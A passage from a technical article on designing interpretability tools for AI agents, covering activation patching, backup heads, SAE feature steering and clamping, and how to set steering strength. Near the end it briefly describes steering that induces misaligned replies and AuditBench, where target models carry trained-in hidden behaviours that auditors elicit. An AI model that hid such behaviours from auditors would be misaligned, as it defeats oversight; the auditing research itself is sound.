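             layer_head_pairs, tokens=None, top_k=10)
```

The call pairs the two lists of prompts, and likewise the two lists of positions, and returns text that gives the patched probabilities minus the clean ones. If the agent leaves `tokens` empty, the text covers only the `top_k` most probable tokens, which may not include the correct answers to both prompts. An agent should therefore name both answers in `tokens`.

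The source run always receives the counterfactual activation, so a call with the clean prompt as the source performs noising. To test sufficiency for the clean answer, an agent can swap the two lists of prompts, but the function's description doesn't include this option.

The function also has no argument for setting an activation to zero or the mean, so the only way to ablate a head is to patch in an activation from an unrelated prompt. According to the agent's instructions, a patched activation might be irrelevant, which would make the patch a full ablation. The same function can therefore either patch or ablate, depending on the prompt the agent wrote, and the returned text doesn't show which it did.

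The most serious limitation is that the code appears to patch one component at a time, since the text lists the changes for each layer-head pair.

### When a fall in probability means "necessary"

The description says that a fall in the correct token's probability means the component is "NECESSARY for optimal performance", and a rise means it was interfering. No change could mean either that the component has no causal influence or that both activations contain the same relevant information, and the description recommends trying several different counterfactuals.

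The rule for a fall has the right direction, since noising tests for necessity. But it has no threshold, so a fall of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.5. It also leaves out what the component is necessary *for*. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This can find components that distinguish the two people, but not those that recognise a question about a political leader, because both prompts are about one.

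The sign of the change can also vary between prompts. Haklay and colleagues checked 40 heads in LLaMA-7B on a task in which the model has to remember which object is in which box. Earlier research had labelled all of them as retrieving the correct object. Over 500 examples, patching a head *raised* the correct object's probability by at least one percentage point in 3% to 18% of cases, depending on the head. Haklay and colleagues suggest that the label may not fit all of the heads. The result also means that an agent testing only one prompt pair would sometimes conclude that a normally helpful head was interfering.

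*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a patching effect combines the component's own contribution with interactions, which are how much that contribution depends on the state of other components. In a GPT-2 circuit, these interactions made some components invisible and inflated the measured effects of others. The interactions grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations, which is a good reason to write counterfactual prompts that differ as little as possible from the originals.

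An unnatural counterfactual can also damage the model in ways unrelated to the question. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a word for a similar one with adding random noise to the word's vector. They used GPT-2 small and sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". On clean prompts, the name mover heads, which copy the answer, put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After a swap, they behaved the same way with the names reversed. After noise, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. The noise also made head 10 in layer 0 appear to hurt performance, although earlier work had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda recommend word swaps wherever possible.

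### When another component compensates

The rule for "no change" has a larger gap, because other components can make up for the ones removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three of GPT-2 small's main name mover heads lowers the logit difference between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups together with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

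The name movers do influence the answer, and the replacement doesn't contain the same information, so neither of the description's two explanations fits. Testing more counterfactuals, as the description recommends, wouldn't help, because the backups can compensate in those tests too.

In a study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backups restored about 70% of what the removed component had contributed. If a backup in the toy model makes up 70% of any loss in $a$, patching in the Italy value lowers the logit difference from 3 to 2.1 instead of 0, and the probability of "Paris" falls from 95% to 89% instead of 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda are not very worried about this masking, because the remaining 30% is usually still visible. The name movers are a harder case because only 11% of the original logit difference was lost.

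Finding the backup itself is harder still. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of a single component in the intact model. Their solution is to measure each candidate $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a set $S$ of main components:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ after } S) - \mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ alone}),$$

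where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output. An irrelevant head scores about zero, and so does a head that matters equally in both conditions. A backup scores high.

They tested the score by ranking the 141 heads other than the name movers. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 60% under ordinary single ablation. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure dropped to 40%, so the score depends on removing the right set. The ranking takes 284 evaluations of the model, which is little compute for a model this small.

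An agent with `run_patching` can't carry out this test, because it can't keep one component patched while it patches another. A small fix is to add an argument, such as `also_patch`, that lists components for the code to replace in both the baseline and the test run. The description would also need to give a third explanation for a null result, that another component compensated.

It's less clear what a backup does before the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it is already active and pushing against the main component's signal, so an ablation merely releases it. The usual account is that it lies dormant until the main component fails. They had four models judge statements as true or false, changed the dose $\lambda$ on the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict, and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the answer. If a dormant component switches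 on, its contribution should stay flat up to some dose and then rise. For 68 of the 81, the contribution instead had a reliable slope, and lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well. Of these 68, 52 opposed the main neurons and 16 supported them. In the name-mover circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, and all seven were opposing.

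This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for the two tasks tested, but other results suggest that released opposition isn't the whole explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. As more were removed, the backup heads contributed more, and other heads that had been suppressing the answer gradually stopped doing so. The paper also tested cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to later heads. The backups then hardly responded, so they must have been reacting to more than the missing direct input.

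A single ablation doesn't justify an agent writing that "head X takes over when head Y fails", because that implies head X was idle before, which the ablation can't show.

### When the counterfactual changes several things

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, notes that the counterfactual prompt "essentially defines the task". The example in the description of `run_patching` defines the task badly, even with the token positions corrected, because its counterfactual changes two things at once. It replaces France and Paris with Austria and Vienna, and it replaces Italy with Germany. If the probability of "Rome" falls, the component may have been carrying information about the country in the question or about the worked example before it. Two calls would distinguish these possibilities, one that changes only Italy and one that changes only the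 France sentence.

The advice on reading the example is also a problem. According to the description, a rise in "Vienna" shows that the component stores the country's identity, and a rise in "Paris" shows that it stores a position. But the advice never mentions Berlin, the capital of Germany. "Paris" could also rise only because "Rome" fell, since probabilities sum to one and a capital already in the prompt is an obvious candidate to gain what "Rome" loses.

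The sentences about John and Mary make a cleaner design possible. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to vary them, each of which traces a different property. With the same two names throughout, there are four arrangements:

| First clause | Who gives | Correct answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | John | Mary, named second | Nothing (clean prompt) |
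| Mary and John | Mary | John, named second | The names, but not their positions |
| Mary and John | John | Mary, named first | The positions, but not the answer |
| John and Mary | Mary | John, named first | Both the answer and its position |

Zhang and Nanda used the last arrangement as the counterfactual in their main experiment, and patching single heads detected only one of the three name movers. When they changed the names in the first clause instead, almost every version of the method detected all three.

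Haklay and colleagues report a run in which this distinction would have helped. Their agent studied head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers. It found that the head attends to the recipient, that its output strongly promotes that person's name, and that ablating it lowered the correct name's probability by 0.08 to 0.16. But patching in the head's output from another prompt didn't make the model produce that prompt's name, so the agent concluded that the head encodes "positional/structural information rather than semantic identity".

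That inference doesn't follow, because a single head could easily carry a name and still fail to change the answer while two other name movers were writing the original name. Patches from the second and third arrangements in the table would have been a fairer test. If the head's output carries a name, the patch that changes only the names should lower the logit difference between Mary and John, and the patch that changes only the positions should do very little. If the output carries a position, the results should be reversed.

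## Steering and feature clamping: adding or setting a direction

Patching needs a second prompt that differs from the first in only one property. Such a prompt is easy to write when the change is swapping Mary for John, but very hard to write when the property is how sycophantic the model is being. Steering and clamping need only the prompt under study. The agent supplies a direction in activation space and a number instead of a second prompt.

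With $h$ for the activation, and without the labels for layer and token, the steering formula is

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

In the toy model, the direction $(-1, 1)$ points away from "Paris" and towards "Rome". Adding $\alpha$ times this direction to $(4, 1)$ gives $(4 - \alpha,\ 1 + \alpha)$, so the logit difference is $3 - 2\alpha$. The two logits are equal at $\alpha = 1.5$, and at $\alpha = 3$ the difference is $-3$, the same as on the Italy prompt.

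### Where the direction comes from

The usual recipe, which researchers popularised in 2023 under names like "activation addition" and "contrastive activation addition", takes two sets of prompts, one with the concept and one without, and subtracts the average activations:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h(x_j^{-})$$

With one prompt in each set, subtracting the France state from the Italy state in the toy model gives $(-3, 3)$. This is three times $(-1, 1)$, so a coefficient of 3 turned the France state into the Italy state. This method needs no SAE, and a tool could let the agent write both sets of prompts. The risk is that $v$ picks up every consistent difference between the sets. If the sycophantic examples are also longer, $v$ will partly represent length.

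An SAE feature's own direction $d_i$ can serve as $v$. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and compared steering with features to steering with difference vectors on seven concepts. For each concept, they computed a difference vector from the few examples they had used to find the feature, then tuned its coefficient by hand. The difference vector worked as well as the feature for gender bias and agreement. For the other five concepts, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the feature gave useful steering. The comparison favours features, because they picked concepts for which feature steering had already succeeded, and averaging so few examples gives a poor difference vector. They expect that difference vectors may do as well or better with more examples,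 and they think features are mainly valuable for finding directions that nobody thought to look for.

An agent can also describe the direction it wants and have code search for it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, which accepts requests such as "find features selective for Spanish text". It runs groups of prompts through the target model and looks for features that are clearly more active on the Spanish ones. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4.0% of them. Searching existing labels would take less compute, but labels can be wrong. One automatic label described a feature as expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting, but further testing showed that the feature mainly responded to informal French.

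A tool that accepts feature descriptions should return the identifier of the feature it chose. Otherwise the same description might select a different direction on the next call, and the agent couldn't repeat its experiment.

### Why clamping keeps the SAE's error

Steering ignores how active a feature already is. Clamping reads the feature's current strength $f$ and adds only what is needed to reach the requested strength $c$:

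$$h' = h + (c - f)\,d$$

Suppose the first number in the toy model's state is the strength $f$ of a feature with direction $d = (1, 0)$. On the France prompt $f = 4$, so clamping it to 8 adds $(4, 0)$ to the state. The state becomes $(8, 1)$ and the logit difference becomes 7.

Code often reaches this result by a longer route, which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out in full. The code runs the SAE to get the feature strengths and the reconstruction $\hat h$, saves the error $e = h - \hat h$, changes one strength from $f$ to $c$, decodes the edited list and adds $e$ back. Because the decoder just computes a weighted sum of directions (plus a constant), the edit changes the reconstruction by exactly $(c - f)d$, and the rest cancels:

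$$\underbrace{\hat h + (c - f)\,d}_{\text{edited reconstruction}} + \underbrace{h - \hat h}_{e} = h + (c - f)\,d$$

If the code writes the edited reconstruction back without the error, the model receives $h - e + (c - f)d$ instead. The call then also removes the error, which the agent didn't ask for, and this second change can be large. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% in the error. In the toy model, suppose an SAE reconstructs (4, 1) as (4, 0). Clamping the first number to 4, its current value, should do nothing, but without the error it raises the logit difference from 3 to 4. A tool's designer can easily test for this problem by clamping a feature to its current strength at every token and checking that the output stays the same.

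The damage is worse when code replaces activations at many layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced every MLP output in an 18-layer model with a reconstruction from features. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. When they added the reconstruction errors back for a given prompt and froze the attention patterns and normalisation, the outputs matched exactly.

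Implementations differ in how they handle the reconstruction error. The steering formula in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) passes on the decoder's output without adding the error back. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), on steering vision models, decodes the features before and after amplifying them and uses only the difference as its steering direction, so whatever the two reconstructions share cancels out. A tool's description should specify which method it uses.

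The drawback of keeping the error $e$ is that it contains any part of the concept the SAE did not capture, so that part stays in the activation even when the agent clamps the feature to zero.

### Setting, multiplying and projecting

An argument called `suppress` or `amplify` could refer to several operations. Besides setting a feature to $c$, code can multiply its current strength by a factor $M$:

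$$h' = h + (M - 1)\,f\,d$$

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) built a tool for studying vision models. It multiplies a feature's strength by $1 + m$, where the control $m$ ranges from −1, which removes the feature, to 1, which doubles its strength.

Code can also remove a direction by projection. For a $d$ of length 1,

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d,$$

which leaves the activation with no component along $d$ at all.

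On the toy model, with $d = (1, 0)$, these calls give the following logit differences:

| Call | France prompt, state (4, 1) | Italy prompt, state (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 | −3 |
| Add 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Set to 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Multiply by 2 | 7 | −2 |
| Project out | −1 | −4 |

Adding, setting and multiplying look identical on the France prompt, but on the Italy prompt adding and setting make the model prefer "Paris", while multiplying leaves "Rome" ahead. An agent that has "amplified" a feature on one prompt therefore can't predict the effect on another unless it knows which operation was used.

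Multiplying can't switch on an inactive feature, because any multiple of zero is zero. It suits questions about what an active feature contributes, which most people who used the tool by Labarta and colleagues asked. Of the eight machine-learning researchers and engineers interviewed, seven mainly suppressed features.

Setting a feature to a fixed value can raise it on some prompts and lower it on others. Clamping the toy feature to 3, for example, lowers its strength on the France prompt and raises it on the Italy prompt. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) added a fixed amount instead, because an average over prompts would otherwise mix suppression with amplification. An agent that clamps can handle the problem by requesting $f$ along with the output. Clamping to a value far above anything in the data also avoids the problem, but it makes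 the activation unnatural.

Projection and clamping to zero give the same result in the toy model only because its two directions are perpendicular. In a real SAE, many directions overlap. Suppose one feature has direction (1, 0) and strength 2, and another has direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5. The activation is their sum, (5, 4). Clamping the first feature to zero leaves (3, 4), which is the second feature's contribution. Projecting out (1, 0) leaves (0, 4), which also removes part of the second feature's contribution. Projection also removes any part of the SAE's error that lies along the direction. Projection is better if an agent needs to be sure that nothing remains along a direction, and clamping is better if the other features must stay intact.

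### Clamping or patching

The best argument for clamping comes from a test that a feature's label could easily have failed. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. They gave the model code in which `foo(x, y)` returns `x * y` and asked for the output of `foo(1, 2)`. The model normally answered 2. With the feature clamped to 5 times its highest recorded strength, it answered 3 and explained that `foo` returns the sum of its arguments. They had chosen the label from text where the feature was active, but tested it on code where the feature should have been inactive.

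A feature for errors in code passed similar tests. On correct code, clamping the feature to 3 times its maximum made the model invent an error message. On code with a misspelled variable, clamping it to −5 times its maximum made the model print the result that the correct code would have given. An agent could run all these tests on any piece of code, without a matching prompt.

To test something similar by patching, an agent would run the same prompt with `x + y` and copy an activation from that run into the original run. If the answer changed to 3, the agent would know that the activation carried enough information to turn multiplication into addition, but not which part of it was responsible, because the patch replaces everything the component computed at that token.

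Patching has a strong case of its own, though. The value it writes is one that the model really produced, at its natural strength. It needs no SAE and no label, and it includes whatever an SAE would have missed. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, puts the appeal of the method down to the careful counterfactual. If the two prompts differ only in `+` and `*`, then so does the information under test, and the result says something about what the component carried on that input. The addition experiment can't establish this. It shows that the feature can make the model add, but the model might rely mostly on other features when it does ordinary addition. (Templeton and colleagues did check this separately, and the feature was among the ten with the strongest estimated effect when the model executed code with an addition function.)

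A patched activation isn't entirely natural either. The model produced the value, but may never have produced it alongside the other activations in the run being patched.

The two methods can be combined by clamping a feature to the strength it has on the counterfactual prompt $x'$:

$$h' = h + \big(f(x') - f(x)\big)\,d$$

In the toy model, the feature has strength 1 on the Italy prompt, so this call gives a logit difference of 0 on the France prompt, just as patching $a$ did. On a real model, it changes one feature and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. This matters because attention heads, like neurons, typically respond to several unrelated things, as *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out. A clamping tool could support the combination with an optional argument such as `value_from_prompt`, which the agent would fill in instead of a number.

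In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes that an agent should compare the predicted side effects of feature steering, concept erasure, activation patching and other methods before choosing among them. The paper is a research agenda and has no results yet. An agent can only choose sensibly if the tool descriptions state which question each method answers: whether a concept *can* drive a behaviour, or what a component carried on a particular input.

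### Values the model never produces

Templeton and colleagues report that clamping a feature typically produced interesting results only at values outside the range they had observed. Clamping a Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum observed value made the model describe itself as the bridge. At around 100 times the maximum, features typically made the model produce nonsense, such as the same token repeated forever.

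They suspect large values are necessary because they clamp one feature at a time, whereas a concept normally activates several related features together. If that's right, a large value on one feature approximates the effect of activating the whole group. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about the concept than about the individual feature, which may have little effect at its normal strength.

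### Features that don't match their labels

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post, objects to naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly. It argues that most of the time the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also found that features are less specific when they are weakly active. For example, their feature for transport infrastructure was weakly active on repair instructions about which through-holes to use. They are reassured that the largest activations have the most impact on behaviour.

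That is a reasonable defence of clamping a feature upwards, because a high value puts the feature in the range where its label fits. It is a weaker defence of clamping to zero, which on ordinary text mostly removes weak activations that the label describes badly. A reader who replied to the same post predicted that removing such a feature would damage some of the model's unrelated abilities if other computations use its weak activations. The reader also acknowledged the code-error experiment as evidence against this, since turning that feature down had the effect expected from its label. An agent that turns a feature down should therefore also test some unrelated prompts.

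Some features have no single correct label. InterpAgent keeps several competing descriptions of a feature and tests each on 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 that shouldn't. For one Gemma-2 feature, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" stayed close together at the top of the ranking, so the system reported that the feature mixes concepts. Clamping this feature to a high value could push the model's output towards either concept.

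Conversely, one concept can be split across several features. In a prompt containing the word "Digital", Ameisen and colleagues found three active features that each respond to the word in different cases and contexts. If an agent clamps one of them to zero and nothing changes, the other two may have been enough to maintain the behavior. Ameisen and colleagues group features with a shared role and change the whole group, so a clamping call should accept a list of features.

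### Features that detect a concept without driving output

A feature may recognise a concept perfectly and still have no useful effect when amplified. Arad and colleagues measured these two roles separately in Gemma-2 models. For each feature, they applied the model's final matrix to the feature's direction and took the 20 vocabulary tokens it most promotes. The *input score* is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are also on this list. The *output score* measures how much a strong intervention on the feature raises the list's highest-ranked token after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

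Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. A layer-8 feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model write "school" repeatedly. A layer-22 feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, and features in the last third mostly had high output scores.

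They then used the output score to choose features on AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades steered replies for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The combined score runs from 0 to 2:

| Method on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
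| SAE features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filtered features score about three times as high as the SAE features in the original AxBench benchmark. The improvement over the same study's unfiltered features is smaller, 1.9 times at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31, so part of the gain must come from other differences in method. Jørgensen and Hansen also got much better results than AxBench, close to those of LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. They labelled features by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, dropped features with low output scores and chose a separate strength for each remaining one. Prompting still did better than either group's features. This matters less for an interpretability agent than for an ordinary user, because the agent's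 task is to learn what a direction does, and it could already get the concept by prompting.

The output score takes a single run of the model, so a feature-search tool could return it next to each label. But a feature scores high only if it promotes its own tokens, so a low score is weak evidence against an abstract feature that works through later layers. Features in the middle of the network scored low on both measures, but Templeton and colleagues took features for code errors and addition from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and these steered well.

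A feature that does drive output can still disturb other things. To first order, adding $\alpha d$ changes a later feature $j$ by

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla_h u_j \cdot d,$$

where the gradient $\nabla_h u_j$ is the direction in which feature $j$ is most sensitive. Any later feature whose sensitive direction overlaps with $d$ will move too. Duan measured these side effects for 300 features in each of four models and tried to predict them from statistics that need no intervention, such as how crowded the SAE's directions are around $d$. Features that the method predicted to be clean did steer more consistently across contexts and disturb fewer other features in GPT-2 small. In Pythia-70M the only confirmed benefit was consistency, in Llama-3.1-8B it was fewer disturbed features, and in Gemma-2-2B the benefit was partial. The best predictor also varied between models, so a designer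 would have to fit the method again for each target model.

### Interventions on attribution-graph features

Ameisen and colleagues use the interventions described so far to test a map of many features at once, rather than a single feature or component. The map, called an *attribution graph*, contains the active features for a given prompt, the prompt's tokens, the reconstruction errors and the likely next tokens, with links that estimate how much each item directly contributes to another. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.

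One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". According to the graph, features for "Digital" and "Analytics" activate features for saying "DA", and these promote "DAG". To check this, they multiplied the activations of one group of features by −1 and measured the other groups. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" features, as expected from the graph. They used −1 because setting features to zero often had too little effect to change the prediction, presumably because the features capture only part of the mechanism. An agent that reads "suppressed" in such a result should know that the code reversed the feature's contribution rather than removing it.

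Each feature writes to several layers, so adding its direction at every one of them during the run can count its effect twice. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the MLP output at layer 2, which normally causes the MLP at layer 3 to add 1. The transcoder learns to reproduce both outputs, so its version of the feature writes 2 at layer 2 and 1 at layer 3. If the code adds 2 at layer 2 during a run, the real MLP at layer 3 still adds its usual 1. The code then adds another 1, so the layer 3 output changes by 2 instead of 1.

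Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with *constrained patching*, which uses activations from the original run to compute the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, then holds them fixed. Layers after the range run normally. The change can't propagate within the range, which makes this a precise test of a particular link. The alternative, *iterative patching*, recomputes the features at each layer in the range so that they reflect the change. It captures more of a feature's total effect, but it has to encode and decode the features repeatedly, and the errors can cascade.

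Holding values fixed makes the result depend on where the range of layers ends. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, a change may reach a feature at layer 3, but the code overwrites most or all of the consequences at layers 4 and 5. The "Analytics" features mostly affect "DAG" through features at layer 13 and later, so a range that includes those layers hides much of the effect. For each group in the acronym experiments, Ameisen and colleagues ended the range where it gave the largest effect on the output, which makes the measured effects look somewhat stronger than they would under a fixed rule. They also froze attention patterns, so these experiments can't detect a feature that works by changing which tokens the model attends to.

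Some of the graph's predictions are guaranteed to hold. With attention frozen, the direct effect of feature A on feature B depends on the same fixed weights used to draw the link between them. If the range ends at B's layer, suppressing A must change B by the predicted amount. Suppose the graph has A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a token. A fall in B after suppressing A then confirms almost nothing, so the agent has to check C and the token. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graph and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the predicted influence on later features and the measured change. This is encouraging, although some of the agreement presumably comes from direct effects of this kind.

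People can change the features in such graphs with the circuit-tracer library from Hanna and colleagues or, for Gemma-2-2B, on Neuronpedia. A version for agents should let the agent choose the last fixed layer, whether to recompute features and whether to freeze attention. The result should include these settings and mark which reported changes are direct effects.

Even when steering changes the final output, the result can make the model's mechanism look neater than it is. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers 95. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the final digit 6, it answered 98, as though it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

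## Setting the strength of an intervention

Unlike patching, steering and clamping need a strength argument, and a bare coefficient is a poor choice for it. If the agent enters 10 for a direction of length 1, the code adds a vector of length 10. That vector is half as long as the residual stream at a token where the stream has length 20, but only a twentieth as long where the stream has length 200.

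The ratio matters because most models rescale the stream to a standard size before each head or MLP uses it as input. Later layers therefore respond mainly to how much the stream's direction has changed. A perpendicular vector of length 10 turns the shorter stream by 27 degrees and the longer one by 3 degrees.

A coefficient that works on one model can be too large for another. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models with directions for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, to see whether they would agree less with users' opinions. They tried coefficients up to 5,000 on Gemma 2 27B but only up to 500 on Qwen 3 32B, whose activations are smaller at the chosen layer. A coefficient of 2,000 worked well on Gemma, but a random direction at the same coefficient made Qwen produce repetitive non-answers.

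### Four units

With a *raw coefficient*, the code computes $h' = h + \alpha v$, and the size of the change depends on the length of $v$. If $v$ is an unscaled difference between two sets of examples, one unit is at least meaningful, because it equals the difference the model itself shows between the two sets. In a model that judges hazards in images, *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) uses this unit for a direction from neutral to threatening scenes. The direction's length was 33 to 59, depending on the layer, and the residual stream's was about 244 to 391, so one unit was only about a seventh of the stream's length.

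A *fraction of the local activation's length* makes the ratio explicit. With $\hat v$ for the direction rescaled to length 1,

$$h' = h + r\,\|h\|\,\hat v.$$

In the opening example, $r$ is 0.5 for the short stream and 0.05 for the long one. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses this formula to compare four ways of finding a direction, varying $r$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

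An agent can still misjudge a strength given as a fraction of activation length if the code rescales the fraction or applies it at many layers. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) scales its directions by each layer's median activation length so that a setting means the same at every depth. But the published code also multiplies by $1 - \text{layer}/31$, so a setting of 0.30 adds 0.29 of the median length at layer 1 and only 0.10 at layer 21. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) uses fractions of just 0.005 to 0.05 but steers every layer at once. In a 24-layer model, 0.05 per layer would add up to 1.2 times the residual stream's length if that length stayed constant.

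For SAE features, the unit can be a *multiple of the feature's maximum observed strength*, as when Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum. With $f$ for the current strength and $k$ for the multiple,

$$h' = h + (k f_{\max} - f)\,d.$$

Expressing strength as a multiple of $f_{\max}$ shows the agent how far it is going beyond any activation found in the data. But $f_{\max}$ depends on which texts were searched, and a single unusual passage can double it. The unit also doesn't account for the length of the residual stream vector, so a multiple of 5 can be mild for one feature and destructive for another.

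The last option is a *target effect*. The agent or designer specifies a score $s$, and the tool searches for the coefficient $\alpha^*$ that produces it:

$$S(\alpha^*) = s$$

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* steers with features unrelated to the prompt and sets each feature's strength separately. A judge (a language model that grades replies) scored from 0 to 100 how well the steered model's first attempt answered the question, and the experimenters chose each feature's strength so that the average score was 30. Llama-3.3-70B then interrupted itself and started again in 7.4% of replies. When all features received the same strength, the rate never rose above 2.7%, because a single strength turned some features' replies into gibberish and hardly affected others.

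Specifying a target effect makes features comparable, but the effect is then not a finding, because the tool searched for a strength that produced it. The agent learns only how strong the intervention had to be. Whatever unit the call accepts, it should therefore also return the length of the added vector as a fraction of the residual stream's length.

### Why more strength can mean less effect

With only two words, the toy model can't show what goes wrong at high strengths, because pushing "Paris" down always pushes "Rome" up. Suppose its vocabulary also contains "pasta", and that each unit of steering lowers the logit for "Paris" by 1, raises "Rome" by 1 and raises "pasta" by 3. On the France prompt, with a starting logit of −5 for "pasta", the probabilities are:

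| Coefficient | "Paris" | "Rome" | "pasta" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| 2 | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| 3 | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| 4 | 0% | 12% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 2% | 98% |

An agent that tried only 0 and 5 would report that the direction makes "Rome" less likely. If $m_i$ is the amount by which one unit of steering raises word $i$'s logit, then

$$\frac{dp_i}{d\alpha} = p_i\Big(m_i - \sum_j p_j m_j\Big).$$

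A word gains probability only while its $m_i$ is above the probability-weighted average. As "pasta" becomes more likely, the average rises above 1 and the probability of "Rome" starts to fall.

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove a general version of this for a simplified language model in which every word belongs to exactly one concept. As the strength increases, the probability of most words rises to a single peak and then falls. Words that belong to the target concept peak at higher strengths than the others, so there is a range of strengths where the concept is prominent and the text is still varied. The peaks also move with the prompt, so no single strength is best for all prompts. The assumptions are unrealistic, but the same rise and fall appeared when they tested eleven real language models.

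Whole replies follow a similar curve. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a sweep over coefficients from 1 to 20 in which the intended trait strengthened, peaked at low to moderate values and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell sharply throughout. The effect doesn't always peak within the tested range. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, found that effects on multiple-choice answers grew steadily with strength, but their system limits how large the added vector can be.

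A low misalignment score can mean that the steering was too weak to have much effect or so strong that it made most replies incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts a reply as misaligned only if it is both harmful and coherent. At strength 1, all 313 replies were coherent and only one was also harmful, which shows that the steering did little. Only 63 replies were coherent at strength 3, and only 4 at strength 5. The count at strength 5 therefore can't exceed 4, however harmful the steered model has become.

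Damage is even harder to see in multiple-choice scores. In Kelkar and colleagues' test, Qwen without steering picked the answer that matched the user's opinion 84% of the time. A broken model that chose at random would pick it about 50% of the time, which looks like a large reduction in sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues therefore flag a setting as degraded if the rate falls to about 50% and the scores resemble those from random directions. An agent that saw only the rate would miss the damage, but it would probably notice if it saw generated text such as "the truth that is the truth" repeated in a loop.

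### AuditBench's sweep

Sheshadri and colleagues chose the steering strength for their auditing tool before giving the tool to an agent. They steered at layer 40 with nine coefficients, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25, asking each of 12 target models 20 questions. Even with one reply per question, that is 2,160 replies for each type of direction. The 12 models covered six of the benchmark's 14 hidden behaviours, each trained in by two methods. A judge that was told the true behaviour decided whether each reply was strong evidence for it, meaning that it revealed the behaviour or pointed clearly to the right area.

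Higher coefficients elicited more evidence but made the text less coherent. The compromise was 0.75 for honesty vectors (differences between honest and deceptive answers) and 1.25 for prefill vectors (differences between replies that open with a confession and replies with a generic opening). The 1.25 setting isn't necessarily stronger, because the two coefficients multiply different vectors.

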